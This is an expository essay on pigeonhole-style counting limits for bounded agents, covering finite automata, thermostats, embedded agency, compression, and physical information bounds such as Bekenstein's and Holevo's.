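# Pigeonhole limits on bounded agents: why a finite system cannot represent or realise every possibility

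## What is counted: states, possibilities and agents

A bounded agent is anything that observes and acts with finite resources, such as a person, a computer program or a simple control device. If an agent has fewer internal states than there are possibilities, it must leave some possibilities out or give several of them the same state. This is called the pigeonhole limit, after the pigeonhole principle in combinatorics: if there are more objects than boxes and every object goes in a box, at least two objects must share one.

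A thermostat whose only internal part is a switch with two positions, on and off, is a simple example of the limit. The room can be too cold, comfortable or too warm. The switch is on when the room is too cold and off otherwise, so the device is in the same state whether the room is comfortable or too warm. This doesn't matter if the thermostat controls only a heater, which should be off in both cases. But if it also controls a cooler, the off position doesn't determine whether the cooler should run, because it should run when the room is too warm but not when the room is comfortable. An engineer could rewire the switch so that a different pair of conditions shares a position, but with three conditions and only two positions, at least two conditions must share one.

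A *state* of a system is a configuration that an observer could reliably tell apart from others and that makes a difference to what the system does. A scratch on the thermostat's casing does not give it an extra state, since the heater runs the same way with or without it. A *possibility* is one complete way things could be, given a fixed list of questions. A system *represents* a possibility when it has a state that stands for it. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to credit even thermostats with beliefs, because such talk can express what people know about a machine's condition. But he held that to have information at all, "we must have a space of possibilities", and that a description of a machine's beliefs has to distinguish its present state from other states it might be in. By that test, the two-position thermostat cannot have one belief for a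 comfortable room and another for an overheated one.

An *omission* occurs when no state stands for a possibility. A designer who never thought about summer may have meant "on" for a cold room and "off" for a comfortable one, and nothing for a hot one. A *collision* occurs when two or more possibilities share a state. The same device can have both problems, because the switch will still be either on or off on a hot day. The hot room therefore shares a state with either the cold room or the comfortable one, even though the designer assigned no state to it.

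Representing a possibility differs from *instantiating* it, which means being the possibility or carrying it out. The distinction matters most for *policies*, which are rules that give an action for every observation or every history of observations. The thermostat instantiates the policy "heat when cold" without having any state that stands for that policy, while a manual can describe the policy without carrying it out. With three possible readings and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies that depend only on the current reading. If the action may depend on the last ten readings, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories and therefore 2⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹ policies.

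The usual model of a device that responds to history with limited memory is the *finite automaton*, a machine that has a fixed, finite set of internal states and updates its current state with each input. Many thermostats work this way. The heater comes on below 19 degrees, goes off above 21, and in between stays as it was. At 20 degrees, whether it is running depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last. The thermostat stores only that fact about the past, and not how long ago the crossing happened.

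Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a general form of the limit in *The World Is Bigger!*, using an automaton with finite internal states and sets of inputs and outputs. An update function maps the current input and state to the next state, and an output function maps them to an action. In a learning system, the state corresponds to the current parameter values, the update function to the learning rule and the output function to the policy. They conclude that, because the set of states is finite, the automaton cannot realise some input-output sequences. This applies the pigeonhole limit to the behaviour a machine can instantiate, regardless of what it can represent.

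### How many possibilities there are

The number of logical possibilities is undefined until we specify which questions a possibility must answer. With n logically independent yes/no questions, there are 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten questions give 1,024 and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Questions that constrain one another give fewer. "Is the room too cold?" and "Is the room too warm?" have four combinations of answers, but both answers cannot be yes, which leaves the thermostat's three conditions: too cold, too warm or neither. Adding a question about whether the window is open gives six. Whether the same thermostat has enough states therefore depends on which questions we include.

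Logicians often model an agent's information as the set of possibilities the agent has not yet excluded. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, gives the example of an agent who learns that at least one of p and q is true. This leaves three of the four combinations of truth values. If the agent then learns that p is false, one combination remains, and the agent now has the information that q is true.

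On this way of modelling information, an agent that keeps track of its own uncertainty in full needs far more states than one that settles on a best guess. To represent its best guess about p and q, an agent needs four states, one for each combination. To represent any consistent body of information about them, it needs a state for each non-empty set of combinations, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15. For ten independent facts, the figures are 1,024 and 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1.

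### Cases that only look possible

The figure of 2ⁿ also assumes a reasoner who sees every logical connection between the answers. In the standard model of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. A logical truth is true in all possible worlds, so the agent automatically knows it, along with every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka. The paper describes the problem as broader than closure under implication, because the standard systems also close knowledge under logical equivalence, conjunction and disjunction.

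No actual person reasons like that. *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (Bjerring, 2010) points out that "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so the standard model cannot describe someone who knows the sum and doubts the theorem. Describing that person requires scenarios (Bjerring's term for maximally specific ways things might be) in which the theorem is false. Hintikka proposed admitting such scenarios in 1975. His "impossible possible worlds" look possible to the reasoner but contain a hidden contradiction.

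Including impossible cases that a reasoner has not ruled out makes the count larger. Two sentences, p and q, can be true or false in four combinations. Adding the sentence "p or q" creates no new possibilities for anyone who understands "or", because each combination already settles whether it is true. A reasoner who treated it as an independent question would have to keep eight cases open, four of them impossible. Few people would miss such a short connection, but everyone misses long ones, and each further sentence whose connection to the rest the reasoner misses can double the number of cases.

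Bjerring argues that a model built from complete scenarios cannot admit subtle impossibilities while excluding obvious ones. A complete scenario settles every question, including whether each intermediate line of a proof is true. If the premises of a valid proof are true in it and the conclusion is false, then at some single step the inputs must be true and the output false. For instance, A and "if A then B" might be true and B false. Any competent reasoner would spot that error. Excluding every scenario that contains one leaves only the logically possible worlds, which makes the modelled agents logically omniscient, while keeping these scenarios allows agents who may fail to draw the simplest inference. Bjerring finds that it does no better to admit only some of the errors or to use partial scenarios, which leave some questions unanswered. His results do not apply to models that replace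 worlds with a list of the sentences an agent accepts and treat reasoning as adding new sentences step by step.

The dispute affects the size of the list but hardly affects whether the pigeonhole limit applies. A reasoner who misses connections has to keep open at least as many cases as an ideal one, so an agent with too few states for the possible cases also has too few for the larger collection. The limit also applies to models built from sentences, because an agent that could accept or not accept each of m sentences, in any combination, would need 2ᵐ states.

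### Agents inside the world they model

The limit would interest few people if the main theories of rational choice had been written with small agents in mind. They mostly concern an agent that, in the description given in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, is larger than its environment. Such an agent can hold an exact model of the environment, think through the consequences of every course of action and, where it is unsure, hold every way the environment could be. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of artificial agents.)

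Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. If he does not know which game it is, he stores every game it could be and discards those that don't match what he sees. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is smaller than it, so on their account she cannot store even one accurate and detailed model of it, let alone several competing ones.

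The best-known formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It covers every environment a computer program could generate. Each program that fits the observations gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. The list of programs is infinite, and no computer can carry out the full calculation.

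An *embedded agent*, by contrast, is part of the world it models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant give such agents four characteristics: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. The pigeonhole limit requires only the difference in size. Lewandowski and colleagues give their embedded agent a clean boundary with inputs and outputs, but it is still limited because it occupies a finite portion of an unbounded environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change by a simple local rule. A ten-by-ten patch of cells has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. Enlarging the patch multiplies that number, but any finite patch is still smaller than the grid.

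Some founders of decision theory were aware of the restriction. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern Bayesian decision theory, held that the theory was valid only in a "small world". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs he used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, whereas in a large world there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. The proverbs don't specify why a bridge can't be crossed in advance. A planner may lack the memory to store all the contingencies, or may have the memory but lack the time to think each one through.

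### Too few states, too little time, and self-reference

Writers on bounded agents often run these obstacles together. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, does separate some of them, listing finite memory, finite computation and a finite channel between agent and world as distinct bounds, and concludes that no physical agent can keep a one-to-one match with the world. Finite memory is enough for that conclusion if the world has more states than the agent. A slow processor delays the agent's answers, and a narrow channel slows its discovery of which possibility is actual, but neither reduces the number of states it has. (Li goes on to derive the necessity of language and logic from thermodynamics, a much more speculative claim on which this separation does not depend.)

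An agent may also fail to exclude a possibility purely for lack of time, as in this example adapted from Jago. A detective knows that at least one of Ann, Bob and Carl is guilty, and that Ann and Bob are both innocent. Under Jago's rules, it takes four steps to show that Carl's innocence would contradict these facts: two to split the statement about Ann and Bob into its halves, and two to strike their names from the list of suspects. A detective with time for four steps can therefore exclude Carl's innocence, but it remains a live possibility for a detective who has the same facts and rules and time for only two. With n cleared suspects, the exclusion takes 2n steps, so n are too few. Jago's weak chess player is in a similar position, since the rules and the board already determine that the intended move is bad.

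MIRI adds that an agent much smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. This qualifies what Demski and Garrabrant write about Emmy, who has no room for a detailed picture of her world but may have room for a short formula that picks it out. A small agent can therefore have a state that stands for an enormous world. The pigeonhole limit restricts how many worlds the agent can represent separately, which cannot exceed its number of states.

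Self-reference causes problems even when an agent has plenty of states and time. MIRI's example is a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. Suppose that only two routes are possible and the mapmaker has a map for each. Whichever map she publishes will be false. More paper or more time to think would not help her, because publishing the map changes where the road goes. An agent's complete model of itself would also have a size problem, because the model would have to be as large as the agent that contains it.

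## The counting proof: some possibilities are left out or merged

An agent cannot represent more possibilities separately than it has states. Suppose there are P possibilities and S states, with P greater than S. An encoding is a rule that assigns a state to each possibility it covers. Covering every possibility without using the same state twice would require P different states, but only S exist. An encoding that covers every possibility therefore has at least one collision, meaning that two possibilities share a state. An encoding without collisions covers at most S possibilities and omits at least P − S. Reserving several states for one possibility doesn't help, because it leaves fewer for the rest.

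This argument holds regardless of what the agent is made of, how fast it works or how clever its encoding is. It also applies to an infinite list of possibilities. If a finite system covers the whole list, at least one state must stand for infinitely many possibilities, because finitely many states with finitely many possibilities each would give a finite total.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the same reasoning to mathematics. An agent with a finite memory can prove only finitely many statements, while arithmetic has infinitely many truths, so the agent must omit some. According to the book, this conclusion does not require Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a deeper result that holds even for a reasoner with unlimited memory.

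### How much a small memory loses

An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, and a world with twelve independent yes/no questions has 4,096 possibilities. If the agent's encoding covers all of them, each state stands for four possibilities on average, so some state stands for at least four. In general, if S states cover P possibilities, some state stands for at least P/S of them.

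At least P − S + 1 possibilities, here 3,073, must share a state with another possibility. If 1,024 possibilities each had a state of their own, no state would be left for the other 3,072. At least one state must therefore be shared, so at most 1,023 possibilities can have their own state, and at least 3,073 must share.

Suppose an observer sees only the agent's state and has to name the actual possibility. The observer can make only one guess per state, so the guesses are correct for at most 1,024 of the 4,096 possibilities. If all possibilities are equally likely, the chance of a correct answer is at most S/P, or 1/4. Choosing the encoding or the guess at random cannot improve on this, because a random method is a mixture of fixed ones, and each fixed one succeeds at most a quarter of the time.

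Very different encodings reach that maximum. The agent could store the answers to ten of the questions and ignore the other two. Each state then stands for four possibilities, so the observer has to guess the other two answers and is right a quarter of the time. Or the agent could give each of 1,023 possibilities its own state and merge the other 3,073 into one. The observer is then certain in 1,023 cases and has one chance in 3,073 in the rest, so the overall success rate is again 1,024 out of 4,096, or a quarter. The agent always has ten of the twelve answers under the first encoding, but has either all of them or hardly any under the second.

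### From possibilities to beliefs to policies

The shortage becomes much worse when an agent must represent its uncertainty, or a plan for every contingency, as well as single possibilities. Five independent yes/no questions give 32 possibilities, and five bits can identify any one of them. If a belief is again the set of possibilities not yet excluded, there are 2³² beliefs, or about 4.3 billion (counting the empty set). Recording an arbitrary belief takes 32 bits, one for each possibility.

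Naming one of 2ⁿ possibilities takes n bits, but specifying an arbitrary set of them takes 2ⁿ bits. For forty yes-or-no questions, a single best guess at all the answers fits into five bytes, while an arbitrary set of possible answer combinations needs about 137 gigabytes.

There are as many policies as sets of possibilities. Suppose an agent observes which of the 32 possibilities defined by the five questions is actual, then either turns on the heater or leaves it off. With two options for each observation, there are 2³² policies, and each corresponds to the set of observations on which the heater runs. Keeping track of which policies another agent might be following requires representing a set of policies, which takes 2³² bits, or about 537 megabytes.

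Some of these sets have short descriptions, such as "every possibility in which the window is open". Most don't, because there are fewer than 2²⁴ strings shorter than 24 bits, so in any fixed language fewer than one in 256 of the 2³² sets can have a description that short. An agent with little memory can still manage well if the beliefs it needs have short descriptions.

Some tasks require an agent to keep track of sets. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) concerns agents that must reach a goal without knowing which of several environments they are in. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the agent's action and chance together determine what happens next.) The paper constructs a family of tasks with 2n environments in which any policy that succeeds with probability one in every environment needs at least 2ⁿ memory states.

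In the first part of such a task, the agent's observations rule out n of the environments and leave n open, and each path through this part leaves a different set open. In the second part, the agent has n actions, which can rule out n more. If two paths led to the same memory state, the agent would have to allow for every environment that either path leaves open, which is more than its n actions can rule out.

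With n = 10 there are twenty environments. An agent would need only twenty states to name one of them, but it needs at least 1,024 to be sure of reaching the goal. The theorem covers only policies that succeed with probability one, so an agent that is allowed to fail occasionally might need fewer.

### Policies that no version of a machine carries out

An agent can follow a policy without having a state for it, as in the thermostat example. But a machine of a given size can also instantiate only a limited number of policies. We find this limit by counting the ways to build the machine and comparing that count with the number of policies.

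A simple thermostat might have two internal states, two possible readings (cold and warm) and two outputs (heat and off), and always start in the same state. For each of the four combinations of current state and reading, the designer chooses the next state and the output, which gives four options. There are therefore at most 4⁴ = 256 such thermostats. A policy for three successive readings chooses an output after each one, based on all the readings so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories of one, two or three readings, and so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. Each thermostat carries out only one policy, so at least 16,384 − 256 = 16,128 policies cannot be carried out by any two-state thermostat.

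The actual shortfall is a little larger, because many versions of the machine behave identically. In some, both states give the same outputs, and in others the machine never reaches its second state. Without the duplicates, there are 148 different policies, fewer than one in a hundred of those possible.

The missing policies include an ordinary one, which is to start the heater only at the third cold reading in a row so that it doesn't respond when someone briefly opens a door. To follow this policy, the thermostat has to distinguish between zero, one and two cold readings just before the present one. With two states, two of these cases must share a state, so the heater will start too early or fail to start on time in at least one of them.

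When policies outnumber versions, some policy must be missing, but having more versions than policies doesn't guarantee that every policy is available. For two readings, the 256 versions of the two-state thermostat carry out only 40 of the 64 possible policies. A policy specifies a pair of responses, one to each reading, in three situations: at the start, after a cold reading and after a warm one. Since the machine has only two states, it can use at most two different pairs. There are four possible pairs, so 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 policies require three different ones and are out of reach.

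Adding memory delays the point at which policies outnumber versions of the machine, but slowly. A machine with 10 bits of memory and the same inputs and outputs has 1,024 states and at most 2²²⁵²⁸ versions, while there are 2³²⁷⁶⁶ policies for fourteen readings. Going from one bit of memory to ten therefore moves that point from the third reading to the fourteenth.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, draws the same contrast for programs. It distinguishes a policy, called an agent function, from an agent program, which runs on a particular machine and produces the actions. Every program on a given machine implements one agent function, but some agent functions can't be implemented by any program on that machine. The paper's example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, so the machine can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs,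 most of which don't play legal chess.

The number of possible policies quickly exceeds even that number. With two possible observations and two actions, there are more policies for 26 steps than there are programs that fit in the 8 megabytes. Russell and Subramanian put more weight on speed. A chess program may find the best move and still lose because its time has run out, so a machine can implement far fewer functions in time than it could eventually compute.

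Using the whole universe as the computer would not remove the problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calculates that a universe with a finite number of states, N, allows at most N different programs and at most Nʰ policies, where h is the number of possible interaction histories. Even with only two actions there are 2ʰ policies, so in a universe with a million states, twenty histories would be enough for the policies to outnumber the programs.

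Random behaviour doesn't avoid the limit either. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at each step could, by luck, take the actions that any given policy prescribes. But it would match that policy for three steps only one time in eight, so it cannot reliably carry it out.

### Histories that end in the same state

In practice, most agents meet the limit in memory, because the number of possible pasts grows at every step while the number of states stays fixed. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define a bounded agent as a finite automaton with a fixed starting state and a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learned parameters are part of the state, so learning moves the agent from one state to another without adding states. According to the paper, the definition fits all agents implemented up to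 that time, including the game-playing systems DQN and MuZero, as long as they have no access to random bits.

Among any S + 1 histories, two must leave such an agent in the same state. It then has the same probability of each action after both histories, and if the same action and observation follow, the update rule produces the same next state. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent's action probabilities can therefore differ after the two histories only if a different action or observation follows.

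A simple example is a device that switches off the light when a room is empty, using door sensors that report each person who enters or leaves. If the device has S states, at least two of the S + 1 histories in which 0, 1, 2, ..., S people have entered must leave it in the same state, perhaps those with three people and eight people. If three people then leave, the room is empty after the first history and has five people in it after the second, but the device does the same thing in both cases. A larger memory would fix this error, but no finite memory is enough for a room that can hold any number of people.

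Lewandowski and colleagues use a general version of this fact to prove that an embedded automaton cannot realise every sequence of inputs and outputs. A finite automaton can recognise only regular patterns, meaning those that require a bounded amount of memory, while an unbounded environment can produce patterns that require more.

With some kinds of memory, it is easy to see which histories are merged. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers players who recall only a fixed number of recent rounds of a repeated game. If two players each have two actions, a round has four possible outcomes, and a memory of up to three rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 states. The first three terms count the states at the start of the game, before three rounds have been played. The paper proves that when all players have such a memory, the probabilities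 of future play depend on the past only through the current memory state. So if two games differ only in their first round, because one player broke an agreement in one of them, the probabilities of play are the same in both from the fifth round on.

A bounded agent also has less choice about which histories to merge than a librarian who reads a whole history and then files it under one of S headings. Suppose we want to know whether the first and latest readings of the day were the same. The librarian needs only two headings, "same" and "different". An agent that updates its state after every reading needs more than two states, because it must also remember the first reading to compare it with the next one. Abel and colleagues point out more generally that state-updating rules are only a subset of the rules that assign states to histories.

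Running a finite system for longer does not give it more states. If a system with S states is closed (nothing enters from outside) and deterministic (each state has exactly one successor), it must return to an earlier state within S steps. Counting the starting moment, S steps include S + 1 moments, so the system must be in the same state at two of them. Because each state always has the same successor, the system then repeats the same sequence of states forever. A 24-hour digital clock that shows only hours and minutes has 1,440 displays. It goes through all of them every day, so it can never show which day it is.

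A closed deterministic machine with 1,024 states and a fixed rule can start in only 1,024 ways, so it can produce at most 1,024 different output sequences. There are 2,048 possible sequences of eleven yes/no outputs, so the machine leaves out at least half of them, even if it passes through every state.

Lewandowski and colleagues write that an automaton cannot represent a behaviour whose period is longer than its number of states. That is correct for a closed system but not for one that keeps receiving new input. A device with a single state that copies its input repeats only when the input does, so its behaviour can have a period of any length. Even with changing input, a bounded agent must return to some earlier state, because otherwise it would need infinitely many states. Abel and colleagues prove this for every bounded agent in every environment, however late one starts observing.

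Returning to the same state does no harm if the situation is also the same in every respect that matters to the agent. Abel and colleagues measure the possible harm by distortion, the largest difference in an agent's performance between two occasions when it is in the same state. In an environment where the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future, an agent that always stores only that observation has zero distortion, even though it forgets all of its earlier history.

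They also give an example where the collision does matter. An environment has two situations, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the other. Acting in one situation brings a reward of −1, and acting in the other brings +1. The agent learns a single value estimate for each action without recording which situation it is in, so the same internal state can come before a loss or a gain. The best plan would be to move when in the bad situation and stay when in the good one, but the agent cannot follow it because it chooses the same way in both. One extra bit would be enough to tell the situations apart.

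### Compression and the choice of what to lose

The counting limit applies to lossless compression, the kind used in ZIP files, which shortens a file so that the exact original can be recovered. Different files must therefore have different compressed versions. There are 4,096 files of 12 bits but only 4,095 shorter bit strings, including the empty string, so no method can shorten them all. With any method, fewer than one in 256 of the files of a given length can shrink by more than one byte.

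A method that shortens even one file must lengthen another. The shortest file that the method shortens has some compressed length N. Every file of length N is shorter than that file was originally, so the method shortens none of them. If it lengthened none of them either, all 2ᴺ would still have length N, and so would the compressed file. That would make 2ᴺ + 1 different strings of N bits, but only 2ᴺ exist.

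Compression is still useful because the files people want to store are far from random. Text repeats words, and neighbouring points in a picture tend to have similar colours. A program can give short codes to files with such regularities and accept slightly longer codes for the rest. One extra bit at the start can indicate whether a short code or the original file follows, so files without a short code need to grow by only one bit. Deflate, a widely used compression method, never needs to add more than 5 bytes for every 65,535 bytes of input.

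The saving can be large even in the 12-bit world. Suppose that eight of the 4,096 possibilities together occur 90% of the time. We can encode each of these eight as a zero followed by three bits, and each of the others as a one followed by its full twelve bits. The average length is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 13 = 4.9 bits. No possibility is left out or merged, but the rare ones need 13 bits, so this code is of no use to an agent that never has more than 10 bits available.

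That agent still has to omit or merge possibilities, but it too benefits when some are much more likely than others. The probability that an observer who reads its state names the right possibility is at most the combined probability of the 1,024 most likely ones. If all 4,096 are equally likely, that limit is the 1/4 given earlier. If the 1,024 most likely ones have a combined probability of 99%, the agent can give each of them its own state, and the observer will be right 99% of the time, even though three quarters of the possibilities have no state of their own. The numbers of states and possibilities are the same in both cases, so the pigeonhole principle alone can't distinguish the large loss in the first from the small loss in the second.

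The counting proof also gives no reason to keep the likely possibilities rather than the unlikely ones. Which to keep depends on what the agent is for, and the most frequent cases aren't always the most important. A heating controller with no state for any rare condition could work correctly on almost every day of the year and still do nothing when a pipe bursts.

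## How many states a physical system has

The counting proof requires a finite number of states, which mathematics alone does not guarantee for a physical system. A voltage can take any value in a range, and an electron's spin can point in any direction. If a physical agent could use such quantities to hold infinitely many states, it could in principle give a separate state to each possibility in any finite set, but evidence from physics indicates that it cannot hold infinitely many.

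### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the information that a system of given size and energy can hold:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

I is the information in bits, so the system has at most 2ᴵ states. R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, and E is its total energy, including the energy mc² of its mass. ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), c is the speed of light (3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second), and ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result to bits.

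A human brain has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms and, if it were round, would fit into a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Its total energy is about 1.26 × 10¹⁷ joules, so the Bekenstein bound limits it to about 2.4 × 10⁴² bits. This limit applies to any object of that mass and size, and a brain uses very little of it. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, so a brain that stored one bit per atom would still be seventeen orders of magnitude below the limit.

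Bekenstein's argument used black holes, whose entropy is proportional to the area of their horizons. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so when an object drops into a black hole, the hole's entropy must rise by at least the entropy of the object. The object's energy E increases the hole's radius r in proportion to E, so the horizon's area grows in proportion to r times E. For a hole just large enough to swallow the object, r is about the object's radius R, so the object's entropy can be at most some constant times RE. Finding the constant 2π takes a more careful calculation.

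The gravitational constant cancels out of the result, which suggests that the limit doesn't come from gravity. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the bound depends only on quantum mechanics and special relativity. Roughly, the uncertainty principle requires any particle confined to a region of size R to have an energy of at least about ħc/R. A total energy E is therefore enough for only about RE/ħc particles, which can be arranged in a limited number of distinguishable ways.

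### How secure the bound is

Physicists disagreed for decades about exactly what the formula means. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, notes that there was no consensus on the constant, or on whether R should be the radius of an enclosing sphere or the system's shortest dimension. Entropy was a worse problem because, in quantum field theory, even empty space fluctuates, and the fluctuations on the two sides of any boundary are correlated. This makes the entropy of a sharply bounded region infinite, even if the region is empty.

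Casini solves this by subtracting the entropy of the empty region from that of the region containing the object. The difference is finite, and he proves that it never exceeds a matching measure of energy. For an object far from the edge of a half-space, that measure is approximately 2πRE (in units where ħ and c are 1), where R is the distance to the edge and E is the object's energy. For an object at the centre of a sphere, in a certain class of field theories, it is about half as much. The proof uses *relative entropy*, which measures how well the state with the object can be distinguished from empty space. The bound follows directly because relative entropy is never negative.

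This version also answers an old objection about the number of particle species. If nature had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ kinds of particle, all equally heavy, choosing which kind to put in the region would seem to store a thousand bits using almost no energy. But each additional kind adds its own fluctuations to the background. Casini shows that with enough kinds, someone who can examine only the region has trouble telling the particle from the background, and the subtracted entropy stops growing.

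But Casini's theorem doesn't directly count states. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, point out that the subtracted entropy can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of memory. They call the common view of the bound as a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, writes that there is not yet a complete, rigorous and model-independent derivation of Bekenstein's original inequality.

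Longo proves a closely related result. For a state confined to a region that fits between two parallel planes 2R apart, the relative entropy between that state and empty space is at most 2πRE. Combining this with a result by Raphael Bousso that Hayden and Wang review gives a limit on memory. Suppose a sender chooses one of several messages, each stored as a different physical state, and a reader can make any measurement inside the region. According to Bousso's result, the reader learns no more about the choice than the average relative entropy between the message states and empty space. If all the messages are confined to the region and have average energy E, the reader therefore learns at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. Telling N equally likely messages apart without error requires learning log₂ N bits, so N can be at most 2 to the power 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), the same limit that Bekenstein's formula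 gives.

This is enough for the counting proof. The derivation assumes flat space with negligible gravity, and states that look exactly like empty space outside the region. Real objects have no perfectly sharp edge, but *Bekenstein Bound for Approximately Local Charged States* (2025) extends Longo's inequality to a class of approximately confined states, up to a small tolerance.

Some disputes about the Bekenstein bound remain. *Bound states and the Bekenstein bound* cites a 2000 paper by Page, "Huge violations of Bekenstein's entropy bound", and Bekenstein's reply from the same year. Hayden and Wang found a violation in a model where a sender with access to all of space transmits to an accelerating receiver who sees only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obey the bound in this model, but *zero-bits*, a weaker resource useful for tasks such as checking whether a quantum state matches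 a given one, can exceed it without limit as the number of particle species grows. The violation disappears when the sender is also restricted in space and energy. An agent that stores its own memories is restricted in this way, because it writes and reads them within a limited region.

### One kilogram and the observable universe

Other estimates count states directly, without Bekenstein's formula. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd estimates how much information a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store if it used all of its energy. He treats the volume as a box of radiation and calculates its maximum entropy, which gives about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees. The estimate counts only photons, but including other particles would change it little, since multiplying the number of species by 10,000 raises the capacity only tenfold.

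Compressing the same kilogram reduces its memory. As a black hole, with a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, it could hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Bekenstein's formula gives exactly this figure for that mass and radius, because black holes reach the bound. The one-litre computer stays about eleven orders of magnitude below the bound for its own size.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same method to everything within the particle horizon, the boundary of the region from which information could have reached us by now. If all the matter in that region became radiation, it could register about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity raises the figure to about 10¹²⁰. The larger figure is less certain because it relies on the holographic principle, a conjecture that the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold. There is also no complete quantum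 theory of gravity to check the figure against.

Three hundred independent yes/no facts have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Recording an arbitrary belief about them takes one bit for each combination, which is more than the roughly 10⁹⁰ bits that Lloyd estimates all the matter in the observable universe could register. His estimate is only an order of magnitude, so the comparison at 300 facts is close, but at 310 facts the requirement is about two thousand times the estimate.

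| System | Capacity in bits | Facts at which one bit per possibility no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram as a black hole (Lloyd) | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 56 |
| One kilogram, one bit per atom | 10²⁵ | 84 |
| One kilogram in one litre (Lloyd) | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 105 |
| Mass and size of a brain (Bekenstein bound) | 2.4 × 10⁴² | 141 |
| Observable universe, matter only (Lloyd) | about 10⁹⁰ | about 300 |
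| Observable universe with gravity (Lloyd) | about 10¹²⁰ | about 400 |

The number of facts hardly depends on the exact capacity, because each further fact doubles the memory required. If the Bekenstein bound were a million times higher, the number for the brain would rise only from 141 to 161, so the disputes about the constant and the meaning of R matter little here. The argument fails only for a system with unlimited capacity.

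### Quantum states and analogue quantities

An agent cannot store an entire library in the direction of one electron's spin and read it back, even though describing that direction exactly would take infinitely many digits. A measurement along any axis has only two outcomes, and it changes the spin, so a second measurement cannot recover the digits that the first one missed. Copying the spin beforehand does not work either, because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown state.

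In 1973, Alexander Holevo proved a general limit, *Holevo's bound*, which implies that a reader can extract at most n bits from n qubits. A qubit is a quantum system with two perfectly distinguishable states, such as a spin. If we store eight equally likely messages as eight different directions of one spin, a reader who has to name the message will be right at most 2/8 of the time. This is the S/P limit from the counting proof, where S is now the number of states that a measurement can perfectly distinguish.

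Quantum memory still has some advantages. We can store two bits in one qubit so that a reader who later wants only one of them, whichever it is, gets it right about 85% of the time, although reading one disturbs the other. With an ordinary bit the best average is 75%, which we get by storing one of the two bits and guessing the other. A qubit can also deliver two bits if the reader already has a second qubit entangled with it, but then the memory consists of two qubits, and Holevo's bound still holds for the pair.

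In ordinary analogue devices, noise limits the number of usable states long before quantum mechanics does. If a component stores a voltage between 0 and 1, and readings can be off by up to a thousandth of a volt in either direction, levels less than two thousandths of a volt apart can be confused. The component therefore has about 500 usable levels, or nine bits. Halving the noise adds only one bit. Storing 100 bits in that voltage would require an error of less than 10⁻³⁰ volts. Lloyd notes that computers using continuous variables obey limits similar to those for digital computers.

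A tiny difference in a voltage or a spin slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next, and an exact physical description would have to include it. But an agent cannot rely on it to treat two possibilities differently, so the difference does not provide two states in the sense used here.

### Notebooks and an infinite universe

People also store information outside their heads. A 200-page notebook with 3,000 characters on each page, chosen from 32 symbols, holds 3 million bits. A person who consults it can distinguish far more cases than one who relies on memory alone, so for many purposes we should count the person and the notebook as one system. That system has at most as many states as the person's number of states multiplied by the notebook's, which is still finite. If each possible combination of yes/no facts takes one bit, the notebook has room for all the combinations of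 21 facts (about 2.1 million) but not of 22 (about 4.2 million). Adding a second notebook of the same size would provide enough bits for 22.

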